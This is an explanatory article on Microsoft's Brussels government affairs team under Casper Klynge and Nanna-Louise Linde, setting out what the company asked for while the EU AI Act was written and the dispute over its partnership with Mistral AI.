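# Microsoft's European government affairs leadership and the EU AI Act

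## Microsoft's Brussels team and the EU AI Act

Microsoft's European government affairs team deals with EU institutions and Europe's national governments. It is centred in Brussels, and much of its work is lobbying. Two Danes have led it through the making and first years of the EU AI Act, a law that sets duties for artificial intelligence according to risk. Casper Klynge, a former diplomat, took charge in March 2020, and Nanna-Louise Linde, a competition lawyer, in September 2022. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, speaks for the company at the highest level. It is disputed whether they supported the law or worked to reduce its requirements.

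### The law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021. The Act then needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed talks, known as the trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Because the trilogue was closed, anyone who wanted a clause changed at that stage had to reach a negotiator, and outsiders can seldom tell who did.

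The Act classifies AI systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's lives, such as software that screens job applicants or rates borrowers' credit. A third group is subject to transparency rules, which require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, for example. The Act adds almost no duties for the many remaining systems, such as spam filters.

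A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. For example, a firm that sells its own hiring software is a provider. It has to manage the system's risks, look after data quality, write the technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the law before selling it. An employer that buys the software is a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep the logs.

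The hiring software might run on a general language model from a third company. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for that company, and much of the later debate was about what duties it should have. Microsoft can play any of these roles. It builds models, sells finished products such as its Copilot assistants, offers other developers' models through its Azure cloud, and uses AI in its own offices. Moving a duty from one role to another could therefore help one Microsoft business and burden another.

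ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and by the time Parliament voted, its members wanted duties for the models themselves, then usually called foundation models. The final text covers "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Providers must document their models, give those companies the information they need, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act associates with "systemic risk", or risk on a large scale, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models, and a voluntary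 Code of Practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they comply.

The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws.

### What the team does and what it costs

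A company's government affairs team drafts its response when the Commission invites written comments on a planned law. The team also meets officials, commissioners' advisers and members of Parliament, and works through trade associations. Microsoft called its team the company's "primary interface" with the European institutions, national governments and other interested parties in a job advertisement on the Public Affairs Council's site, *Government Affairs Director* (2026).

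One person may do several of these jobs. Quang-Minh Lepescheux leads Microsoft's dealings with Parliament, the Council and the governments that hold the Council's rotating presidency. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Lepescheux Quang-Minh*, he has also chaired the European Parliament task force of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU since November 2023, the month before the AI Act deal. This is common in Brussels and not improper, but a member of Parliament who hears from both Microsoft and the Chamber has not necessarily heard from two independent sources.

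Microsoft also works on the Act in national capitals, since national governments make up the Council. Its German subsidiary declared in June 2024 that it had followed the AI Act in Germany, particularly during the trilogue. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an extract from the German parliament's lobby register, lists the subsidiary's stated aims as a risk-based approach and a sensible division of responsibilities.

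The main record of Microsoft's lobbying in Brussels is the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending and staff. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* reproduces the company's entry for July 2023 to June 2024, which covers most of the trilogue. Microsoft declared lobbying spending of between €7 million and €8 million. It listed 15 people, 13 at half their working time and two at a tenth, or 6.7 full-time posts. Five outside firms received a total of between €1.3 million and €1.8 million, roughly a fifth of the budget, and nearly half of that went to one consultancy, Burson Cohn & Wolfe. The company also listed 49 memberships, partnerships and sponsorships, ranging from big business lobbies such as DIGITALEUROPE and BusinessEurope to think tanks such as Bruegel.

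These figures cover every EU file that Microsoft follows, from AI to the circular economy, so they don't show what the company spent on the AI Act. The headcount excludes executives and experts who attend only occasional meetings, so it may well exclude Smith. Microsoft describes the spending figure as broad, including blogs, conferences and sponsorships. The company supplies all of this information itself. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, complains in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that the register is "riddled with inaccurate data" and that too few staff check it.

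LobbyControl put Microsoft's declared lobbying budget at €7 million in May 2026, 40% more than in 2020. Meta (€10 million or more), Amazon (€9 million) and Apple (€8 million) all declared more. Euronews (2025), citing campaigners' research, reported that Microsoft's budget had risen by €2 million in two years. The 40% increase since 2020 is also €2 million, so the budget seems to have been roughly flat until about 2023 and to have grown afterwards. The AI Act was in its last stages then, but two other large laws, on digital markets and on online content, were also taking effect, and the figures don't show how much of the growth relates to each law.

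The Commission's list of meetings is an incomplete record of Microsoft's lobbying on the AI Act. LobbyFacts counts 221 high-level meetings with Microsoft in the Commission's records from December 2014 to February 2025, some of them probably duplicates. Only one meeting between June 2022 and February 2025, with Werner Stengg on 2 March 2023, has the AI Act as its stated subject. Stengg was an adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, who herself met the company eight weeks later about "large language models and search". The actual number of meetings about the Act is probably much higher, because until 2025 the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their advisers and its most senior officials, and the list does not cover Parliament or the Council, where many of the changes to the text originated.

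### From Klynge to Linde

Denmark created the world's first technology ambassador post in 2017. Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, reasoned that the largest technology companies had come to matter to Danes as much as many countries did, and that Denmark should deal with them through diplomacy. Klynge took the job and worked from Silicon Valley. He had been ambassador to Indonesia and to Cyprus. According to Nordic Edge's *Casper Klynge*, he had also headed an EU planning mission in Kosovo and served as deputy head of a NATO reconstruction team in Afghanistan.

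In January 2020, Microsoft announced that Klynge would become its vice president for European government affairs (Microsoft, 2020). He succeeded John Frank, who was leaving Brussels to open the company's office to the United Nations in New York. Klynge started on 1 March.

Klynge, a diplomat who had represented a government to the technology industry, went to work for one of the industry's largest companies. Critics of lobbying call such moves the revolving door, and LobbyControl lists hiring former politicians with valuable contacts among corporate lobbyists' usual techniques. That complaint is general, and Klynge was an official rather than a politician, but the concern also applies to him because he knew the people on the government side and how they prepared for talks with companies like Microsoft.

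Klynge came closest to replying to his critics four months into the job, in *New crew, (almost) same mission*. He wrote that people kept asking whether the change had been enormous, but that he saw mostly continuity. He had helped governments understand the industry, and now, he said, "I'm helping Microsoft understand and support European priorities." This does not answer the critics' harder question, because it leaves open what happens when European priorities differ from the interests of Microsoft, which he works for as a vice president. There is no public evidence, though, that he misused anything he had learned while working for Denmark.

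Klynge discussed regulation in an interview at a POLITICO summit in June 2021, about seven weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe*, Microsoft's summary of the interview, reports that he called it a "misconception" that technology companies like Microsoft are against regulation. He said most of the coming rules were "very much aligned" with what the company thought important. He supported regulating high-risk uses of AI but warned against stifling innovation. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but the proposal focused on particular uses of AI and had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so his welcome is weak evidence of how Microsoft would respond to the stricter versions that came later.

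Sources give inconsistent dates for Klynge's departure from Microsoft. The Org's *Casper Klynge*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists him as starting at the Danish Chamber of Commerce in November 2022 but staying on DIGITALEUROPE's executive board until December. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Nanna-Louise Linde* lists Linde in his old post from September 2022. September is the better date for the handover, because in Microsoft's *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*, an interview to mark her appointment, Linde said she had spent part of her first few weeks at events around the UN General Assembly and at the Athens Democracy Forum, both of which fall in early autumn. Klynge could easily have kept the board seat for a few months, or the profile may be wrong. After the Chamber he went to Zscaler, an American cloud security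 company.

Klynge therefore led the team while the Commission drafted the Act and for the first year and a half of talks on it, and left before ChatGPT came out. The Council's final position, Parliament's vote and the whole trilogue came during Linde's tenure, as did Microsoft's partnership with the French start-up Mistral AI in February 2024.

Linde practised competition law at a large Danish firm, joined Microsoft in 2005 as legal director for Denmark and Norway, and rose to run legal and government matters in 32 countries of Central and Eastern Europe. In the same interview, Microsoft quoted her as wanting regulation that "puts guardrails in place", because people will not make full use of technology they distrust. She also said that the speed of innovation makes it hard to write laws that last. She called the scrutiny of Europe's dependence on American suppliers valid, but argued that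 a country can sometimes keep its sovereignty only by working with others. Her example was Ukraine, which moved its digital infrastructure to the public cloud abroad as a precaution and so kept its government working when Russia attacked the government's data centre. This is a strong example, but it concerns an attack by an enemy, and many Europeans who worry about American suppliers are worried about the American government.

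She still held the post in August 2026, when Microsoft's *About this Blog*, the page introducing its EU policy blog, named her as head of the team. There has been no sign of a successor since.

### Who speaks for Microsoft

Klynge reported directly to Smith and sat on the leadership team of the company's legal and external affairs group. It is less clear whom Linde reports to today. Microsoft has since given Lisa Monaco, a former US deputity attorney general, the title of president of global affairs, a job that Governance Intelligence describes as cybersecurity policy and work with governments around the world. Monaco appears opposite a German foreign ministry official in Microsoft's *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (2026), the invitation to an event in Berlin that May. The Brussels policy team has a separate leader below Linde, a position Microsoft advertised on the job site Y-Axis in December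 2025 (*Senior Director Public Policy*, 2025).

The vice president often appears in public with a colleague who knows the subject. Klynge signed posts on the Microsoft policy blog with the company's chief environmental officer on climate law and with a deputy general counsel on rules for dominant platforms. The blog's index shows that Linde signed alone in 2023 on cloud gaming and on changes to Office licensing, both matters of competition, her own field. Smith takes some of the senior meetings himself. In October 2022, a few weeks after Linde took over, he met Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, about child sexual abuse online.

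The Office of Responsible AI also speaks for Microsoft on AI. It sets the company's internal rules for building and releasing AI systems, and Natasha Crampton led it while the Act was being developed. Roughly, the government affairs team argues with lawmakers about what the law should be, and the Office of Responsible AI works out what the company must do to follow it, but the roles overlap. In July 2026, Microsoft's responsible AI chief argued in Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026) that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone", which is nearly what Linde had said about sovereignty in 2022.

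Microsoft has sometimes not responded to criticism of its lobbying. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, argued that large technology companies had shaped the Digital Omnibus article by article. Microsoft did not answer an invitation to reply, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Microsoft did not respond*.

Microsoft says it supported the AI Act and asked for duties to fall on those best placed to carry them out. Its critics say it worked to lighten its own duties, and some suspect that Mistral did part of that work for it.

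## What Microsoft asked for while the AI Act was written

From 2020 to 2023, Microsoft repeatedly told the EU that legal duties should fall on whoever is best placed to carry them out. Few people in Brussels disputed this principle, but they disagreed about who is best placed when one company builds an AI system and another uses it in a risky way. Microsoft made its case in published responses and blog posts, which don't include everything it sent to negotiators.

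### Microsoft's case

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out ideas before a draft law, and invited comments. Microsoft replied in June. Klynge's *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* summarised the reply as five suggestions. Developers should adopt governance standards and disclose the limits and risks of their systems, and the law should require this, at least for high-risk uses, if they don't do it voluntarily. The cost of compliance should not keep products off the market when AI makes them safer. Risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights should have different rules. Lawmakers should use existing law where they can. The law should say which requirements apply to developers, deployers and end users, and "impose responsibilities on those best placed to comply with them".

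That last idea came from the Commission as much as from Microsoft. BSA, a software industry association that lists Microsoft as a member, pointed out in August 2021 that the White Paper had already said requirements should go to the actor best placed to address the risk. Klynge's wording differs slightly, referring to complying with a requirement rather than addressing a risk. Usually the same company can do both, but sometimes a company can complete the paperwork for a system whose faults it cannot fix. Much of the later dispute was about that case.

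The Commission modelled its April 2021 draft on EU product safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer. The draft therefore put most duties on providers and fewer on "users", its name for deployers. About six months later, Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* supported the draft's "vision and direction" but asked for changes in three areas.

One of Microsoft's requests concerned how the Act divided roles. Microsoft wanted it to add a "deployer", responsible for how it uses a system. It also wanted the articles to mention "technology suppliers", who appeared only in Recital 60, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text. It wanted accountability to go to those closest to the people affected, especially for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the draft.

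Microsoft also called the draft too prescriptive and asked for requirements based on outcomes and processes, which would set the result a company must reach or the procedure it must follow but leave the method open. The post gave no example, but BSA cited Article 10(3) of the draft, which required training data to be "free of errors and complete". BSA considered this impossible. A process-based rule would have the company look for errors and correct the ones that matter. But an inspector can check a fixed requirement more easily than a process, and a company can follow a process faithfully and still sell a bad system.

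Microsoft's remaining request concerned post-market monitoring, the duty to watch how a system performs after sale and act on problems. Article 61 of the draft assigned this duty to the provider. Microsoft wanted it placed as close as possible to where the system is used, which usually means with the customer.

By the time Smith spoke in Brussels on 29 June 2023, Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models, and Microsoft was no longer asking only for rules on how AI is used. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) argued that the rules should follow the layers of the technology. Companies that build or use applications would obey existing law plus any duties specific to AI. Separate obligations would apply to the underlying models, but only to "a defined class of highly capable foundation models". Operators of the data centres where companies develop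 and run those models would also have obligations.

Smith also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. The government would define which systems count. Operators would have to build in a way to bring the system safely under control, much as engineers build brakes into lifts and trains, and they would have to test it regularly. As a second layer of protection, the systems could run only in licensed data centres. This would bind Microsoft, but it would also suit the company, which already owns many data centres and could afford the licence.

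In the paper, Smith proposed licences for models, along with the brakes and the data centre duties, as part of a voluntary code for the G7 countries, whose governments would agree to adopt it in their own systems. He did not ask the EU to write the licences into the AI Act. The proposal went further than the Act, but no regulator could have enforced it until those governments adopted it.

Smith said Microsoft "fully" supported the Act's post-market monitoring duty on developers of high-risk systems, a duty the company had wanted to move in 2021. The two positions are compatible if a customer who creates a high-risk use counts as the developer, but Smith didn't say so.

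### The restaurant with one service and two uses

Microsoft's 2021 post illustrated the problem with a restaurant that buys a text-analysis service. The restaurant first uses it to scan customer reviews for praise, which is low-risk. It then uses the same service, unchanged by the supplier, to scan CVs for keywords and shortlist job applicants, so a fault in the software could now unfairly deny someone a job.

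Neither the draft nor the final Act imposes high-risk duties for scanning reviews. Scanning CVs is a harder case. In its 2021 draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, the European Commission made recruitment software high-risk (Annex III, point 4). But the draft judged a system by its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, and the supplier had sold this one for analysing text in general. Under Article 28, a customer became the provider if it changed the purpose of a high-risk system, and this system had not been high-risk to begin with. It was therefore unclear who had to do the provider's work under Article 16. The restaurant's own duties under Article 29, to follow the instructions and monitor the system, also applied only if the system was high-risk.

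Microsoft had found a real flaw, whatever its reasons for pointing it out, but BSA and the Mozilla Foundation read the gap in opposite ways. BSA feared that developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet every requirement or else forbid their customers by contract to use the systems in the areas the Act covered. It also feared that a developer could become subject to the high-risk rules retroactively because of something a customer did. The Mozilla Foundation thought the same draft effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several requirements.

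Under Microsoft's proposal, the restaurant, as deployer, would be responsible for using the service on CVs and would have to protect the applicants and watch for problems. The supplier would still have to test the service, be transparent about it and have governance procedures. BSA's paper was more specific than Microsoft's post, which did not go through the draft's duties article by article. The paper proposed a new category in Article 28, under which a customer who uses, trains or modifies a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk would become the provider. The restaurant would then have all the duties in Article 16.

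The final Act does nearly the same. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Scanning CVs seems to count as such a change, so the restaurant would take on the provider's duties in Article 16 as well as the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 6(3) exempts some minor and preparatory tools, but never one that profiles people, and software that shortlists applicants by their skills probably does. The supplier stops being the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) obliges it to help the new provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

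The supplier owes the restaurant none of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's terms rule out CV screening and the restaurant uses the system for it anyway, the restaurant may have to do all the provider's work alone. If the service runs on a general-purpose AI model, the model's provider still has duties under Article 53, but those concern the model, not its use on CVs.

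If the restaurant had bought CV-screening software, the supplier would be the provider and the restaurant only a deployer. Its duties would be much lighter, though Article 26(7) would require it to tell affected workers about the system. So the restaurant has heavier duties when it uses the cheap general tool, and it may not know that it has become a provider. It has some time to learn this, because the deployer duties for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

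### What a customer cannot fix

Microsoft's example favours suppliers because the restaurant itself creates the risk. If the service instead ranked applicants with foreign names lower because of the data the supplier trained it on, the restaurant would have chosen the use but not caused the fault. It could stop using the service, or test it if it had staff who knew how, but it couldn't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

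Researchers from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, and several other organisations made this argument in April 2023, with more than 50 signatories. They wrote that the risks of general-purpose models pass to many products and "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", because companies further down the chain lack the resources, access and ability to deal with all of these risks. If the law regulated only applications, a developer could profit from every product built on its model without being responsible for any. The researchers also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. This warning applies directly to the exception in Article 25(2).

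Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and one of the signatories, said in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) that an exemption would spare companies "who make extraordinarily important choices about how these models are shaped". Microsoft declined to comment for the article.

Microsoft's best reply is in its 2021 post, where it wrote that suppliers "frequently have no visibility" of how customers build a service into their own systems. It added that suppliers are still responsible for developing their systems carefully, including by testing them and being transparent.

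This is a good reason not to make the supplier judge whether a restaurant should screen CVs by keyword. But the supplier can look for bias in its model without knowing any of its customers, so this doesn't excuse it from doing so. Microsoft accepted as much when it kept testing among a supplier's responsibilities, which leaves open how much testing the law should require. A cloud supplier can also find out more than someone who sells software on a disc, by asking its customers what they are doing, and it can set conditions. Smith's 2023 paper recommended "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify who their clients are and to spot suspicious activity.

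Mozilla (2022) had already suggested a compromise in which the original provider would share responsibility with whoever adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. It also warned that putting the whole burden on people who publish open-source models could stifle safety research. So some of the industry's critics agreed with Microsoft that the original developer should not bear all the responsibility.

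### Lobbying over general-purpose AI

Critics also point to what Microsoft and its trade associations did as the EU moved towards regulating general-purpose AI. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for such systems. That September ten associations, including BSA (2022), urged the EU to reject the idea. They said it would impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and damage open-source development.

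On 7 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic wrote to Czech ministers, whose country had taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU. Its *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) said there was "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, arguing that a developer cannot meet high-risk requirements without knowing what customers will use its system for. It called for direct legal duties on deployers, who could then get help from developers through contracts. Perrigo reported that Microsoft co-signed the letter. Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, attributed it to Microsoft alone, which overstates the company's part because Czech companies and academics also signed.

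Schyns also reported that in July 2021 Microsoft's lobbyists discussed the draft's possible effect on start-ups and small firms with Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department in charge of the Act. Some representatives of small firms saw their interests differently. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, said large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the BSA letter. The Alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for them and thought excluding general-purpose AI would leave small firms with the work of complying. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Microsoft, did sign. It told Schyns that it forms its positions with its start-up members and that the proposed duties would affect many European start-ups as well.

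By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had declared 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Schyns counted 14 with Microsoft, 28 with Google and 18 with BEUC, a consumer organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that March was the busiest month of 2023, with 67 meetings, four of them with Microsoft. That month Parliament's lead negotiators were proposing to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later chose separate and lighter duties for foundation models, which the Observatory attributes to the lobbying. That may be right, but conservative members such as Axel Voss also objected that the proposal would make harmless activities high-risk, and the number of meetings doesn't show which arguments persuaded Parliament.

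The evidence is better for March 2023, when Microsoft asked for rules focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Commission minutes obtained by the Observatory. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, told the Observatory that Microsoft's ethics team had pressed for voluntary instead of mandatory commitments. Her account is one side of a private conversation. If it's accurate, the team was asking for less regulation than Klynge had offered in 2020, when Microsoft accepted that there should be legal rules where voluntary disclosure failed.

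Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the Observatory, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that technology companies called for regulation in public while in private they "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models". This fits Microsoft only in part. The company did oppose separate rules for general-purpose AI, but openly, in a published letter and through BSA's press releases. Its position up to March 2023 contrasts more clearly with Smith's in June, when he asked for duties on the most capable models. ChatGPT may have changed the company's mind, or Microsoft may have seen that Parliament would regulate models anyway and decided to argue for covering only a narrow class of them. Its public statements are consistent with both explanations.

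### What the final Act contains

The table compares Microsoft's main requests with the final Act. Two other organisations wanted similar things. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) argued that in practice only the user can manage many of the duties, and that companies should be free to divide them by contract. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, wanted clearer definitions of providers, deployers and affected people.

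| Request | Final Act | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| A separate role for deployers (2021) | Yes: Articles 3(4) and 26, which build on the draft's "user" | BSA; AlgorithmWatch on clearer definitions |
| More responsibility for customers who create a high-risk use (2021) | Yes: Article 25(1)(c), with a duty on suppliers to help that has an exception | BSA, DIGITALEUROPE |
| Requirements based on outcomes and processes (2021) | Partly: Article 10(3) now wants error-free data "to the best extent possible" | BSA; DIGITALEUROPE on more flexible requirements |
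| Post-market monitoring closest to use (2021) | Mostly no: Article 72 leaves it with providers, while deployers watch the system and report problems | DIGITALEUROPE, in general terms |
| No section on general-purpose AI (joint letter, 2022) | No: Chapter V covers general-purpose models | BSA and other associations |
| Duties for highly capable models (2023) | Yes, but lighter duties also apply to other general-purpose models: Articles 53 and 55 | Parliament and AI Now Institute, both for a wider group of models |
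| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure (2023) | Partly: Article 14 requires a means of stopping any high-risk system | The Commission, in its 2021 draft |
| Licences for models and data centres (2023, for a G7 code) | No: developers only notify the Commission of the most capable models | |

Microsoft got the most of what it asked for on the division of duties between supplier and customer. Article 25(1)(c) is close to the clause that BSA proposed in August 2021. Microsoft belongs to BSA and lists a tie to DIGITALEUROPE, so neither group counts as independent support. But according to Schyns, the US government made a similar request in September 2022, urging the Council to distinguish original developers from the organisations that deploy a system for high-risk purposes. The Commission had favoured the "best placed" principle before Microsoft answered its White Paper.

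The exception in Article 25(2) is also hard to trace to anyone. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reported that BSA and other associations asked the negotiators in September 2023 to let developers prohibit high-risk uses of their systems. The final Act rewards suppliers that do so. However, the Council's text of December 2022 already freed providers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk requirements if they ruled out all high-risk uses, so the associations may only have helped to keep an idea that governments had already accepted. BSA also represents IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and many others, so even proof that its letter saved the clause would not show that Microsoft in particular was responsible.

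## The Mistral deal and the charge of lobbying by proxy

Until February 2024, critics of Microsoft's lobbying complained about the company's own staff and its trade associations. That month Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that had spent the previous autumn campaigning against binding rules for foundation models. Some members of the European Parliament began to suspect that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing gives some support to their suspicion, but no one has published evidence that the two companies planned their lobbying together.

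### Mistral's campaign

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 after working for large American technology companies. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that they had seen an oligopoly forming and wanted to counter it, according to the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Their first product was a language model that anyone could download, change and run. Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, was also a co-founder and shareholder. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of his hearing, *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

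Mistral had remarkable access for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, whose Commission department was in charge of the Act, little more than two months after the company was founded. Social Europe reported that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer, with O in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral to dinner with another French AI start-up, Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next.

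The German start-up Aleph Alpha made much the same case. It had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and in its lobbying papers it asked lawmakers to regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives. Afterwards, Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The three governments resisted the duties that Parliament had voted for in June. Since the Council had to agree to the text, their resistance endangered the whole law.

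The December deal kept rules for models but made them lighter. According to the Observatory, negotiators deleted most of the obligations Parliament had proposed, such as fundamental rights checks. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the result was "perfectly manageable for us".

### The partnership

Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership on 26 February 2024, about eleven weeks after the deal on the Act. The fullest public description is in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft invested €15 million in convertible bonds, loans that would turn into shares when Mistral next raised money. Mistral agreed to do some of its computing on Azure and to offer its flagship commercial models there for a number of years. The companies expected they might also work together on models for particular industries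 and on services for the European public sector. The CMA blacked out the amounts of computing and the length of the contracts at the companies' request.

On the same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most advanced model, through its own platform and Azure. It kept the model proprietary, which surprised people who had admired the company for its open models.

The announcement surprised lawmakers, but part of the relationship had been public for three months. On 15 November 2023, more than three weeks before the deal on the Act, Microsoft (2023) told developers they would be able to use "upcoming premium models from Mistral" through Azure. The same sentence named models from Meta and from G42, an Emirati company. Microsoft also added Mistral 7B, one of the start-up's open models, to its catalogue then. Neither company had mentioned an investment, which is a much bigger commitment than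 a catalogue listing.

### The accusation

Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green member who had also complained of pressure from Microsoft's ethics team, made the harshest accusation. France had argued that strict rules would hurt European start-ups. The day after the announcement, she called that argument "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby" and said that "European regulators have been played", as RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny* reported. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said the deal raised legitimate questions about how Mistral and the French government had behaved during the negotiations. She wanted an investigation, partly because money and power were concentrated in the industry.

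Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" after the large American companies had lobbied for months. It also cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. A proxy would have been useful to Microsoft, because it had publicly asked for duties on highly capable models in June 2023 and could not easily campaign against them in its own name.

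The report that Microsoft's lobbying faded is important because the rest of the evidence is mostly about Mistral. But the report is second-hand, from people the Observatory does not name, and the decline it describes has a simpler explanation. If a French company is already making an argument in Paris that suits Microsoft, Microsoft can lobby less without any agreement.

The final text is also an odd result for a campaign on Microsoft's behalf. The Observatory itself wrote in early 2024 that only GPT-4, and none of Mistral's models, exceeded the computing threshold for the heavier duties on models with systemic risk. GPT-4 belongs to OpenAI, Microsoft's main AI partner, and Microsoft builds products on it. *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, Bourgeot's analysis for the French think tank IRIS, says the other concessions mainly helped open-source models. They therefore did little for a proprietary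 model like Mistral Large and may help Mistral's future open-source competitors. This doesn't rule out a proxy campaign, since Mistral had asked for more than it got, but Mistral gained more from the outcome than Microsoft did.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, took a milder view. He called the lobbying by companies like Mistral "legitimate but strong" and said the news showed that Parliament had been right not to weaken its ambitions on the safety of models with systemic risk. He was defending a deal he had helped to make, but he had a point about the most capable models, because the duties for them survived.

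### When the talks took place

More evidence about the dates came in June 2024. In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2024) reported Brad Smith as saying that the talks over Microsoft's investment had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the Act.

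This is very probably right, though Smith's phrase is vague. The trilogue was still going on three months before the announcement, on 26 November, but was over by 26 December, two months before it. Most people would not call two months "some months", and the catalogue announcement shows that the companies had reached some kind of understanding by mid-November. Orru (2024), reporting for Dow Jones, wrote that Mistral had raised just over $500 million by December 2023 "while also committing to sell small stakes" to companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Salesforce. If Mistral made its commitment to Microsoft in December or earlier, the companies had settled the outline of the investment at about the time of the deal on the Act, but Orru's sentence leaves the date of the commitment unclear.

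The overlap gave the companies an opportunity to coordinate and Mistral a reason to please Microsoft, but it does not show that they coordinated. Like any young AI company, Mistral needed money, computing power and customers, and it was seeking all of these from several large companies at once. It had also begun lobbying by the summer, before any publicly known talks with Microsoft. A change in its position after the talks began would be much better evidence of coordination, but nothing published shows one.

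The evidence better supports a smaller complaint about disclosure. Mistral asked governments to protect it as a European alternative to the American companies while it was probably negotiating an investment from one of them, Microsoft, and there is no sign that it told lawmakers about any such talks. They might well have wanted to know, even if Microsoft never discussed the Act with Mistral.

### The replies

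Coulter reports in *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* that a French finance ministry official said the ministry learned of the partnership on the day it was announced and had not known about the project while the EU was writing the Act. The official called the partnership "great news" for a young French company. The denial comes from an unnamed official of the government under suspicion, but it is plausible because France had its own reasons to protect a French start-up. The denial does not settle whether Mistral told the government less than it should have.

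Microsoft and Mistral at first declined to comment on the accusations. Mensch then wrote on X that Mistral had "a reselling agreement with Microsoft" alongside similar partnerships, and that it remained committed to being an independent European company. His post did not address the lobbying.

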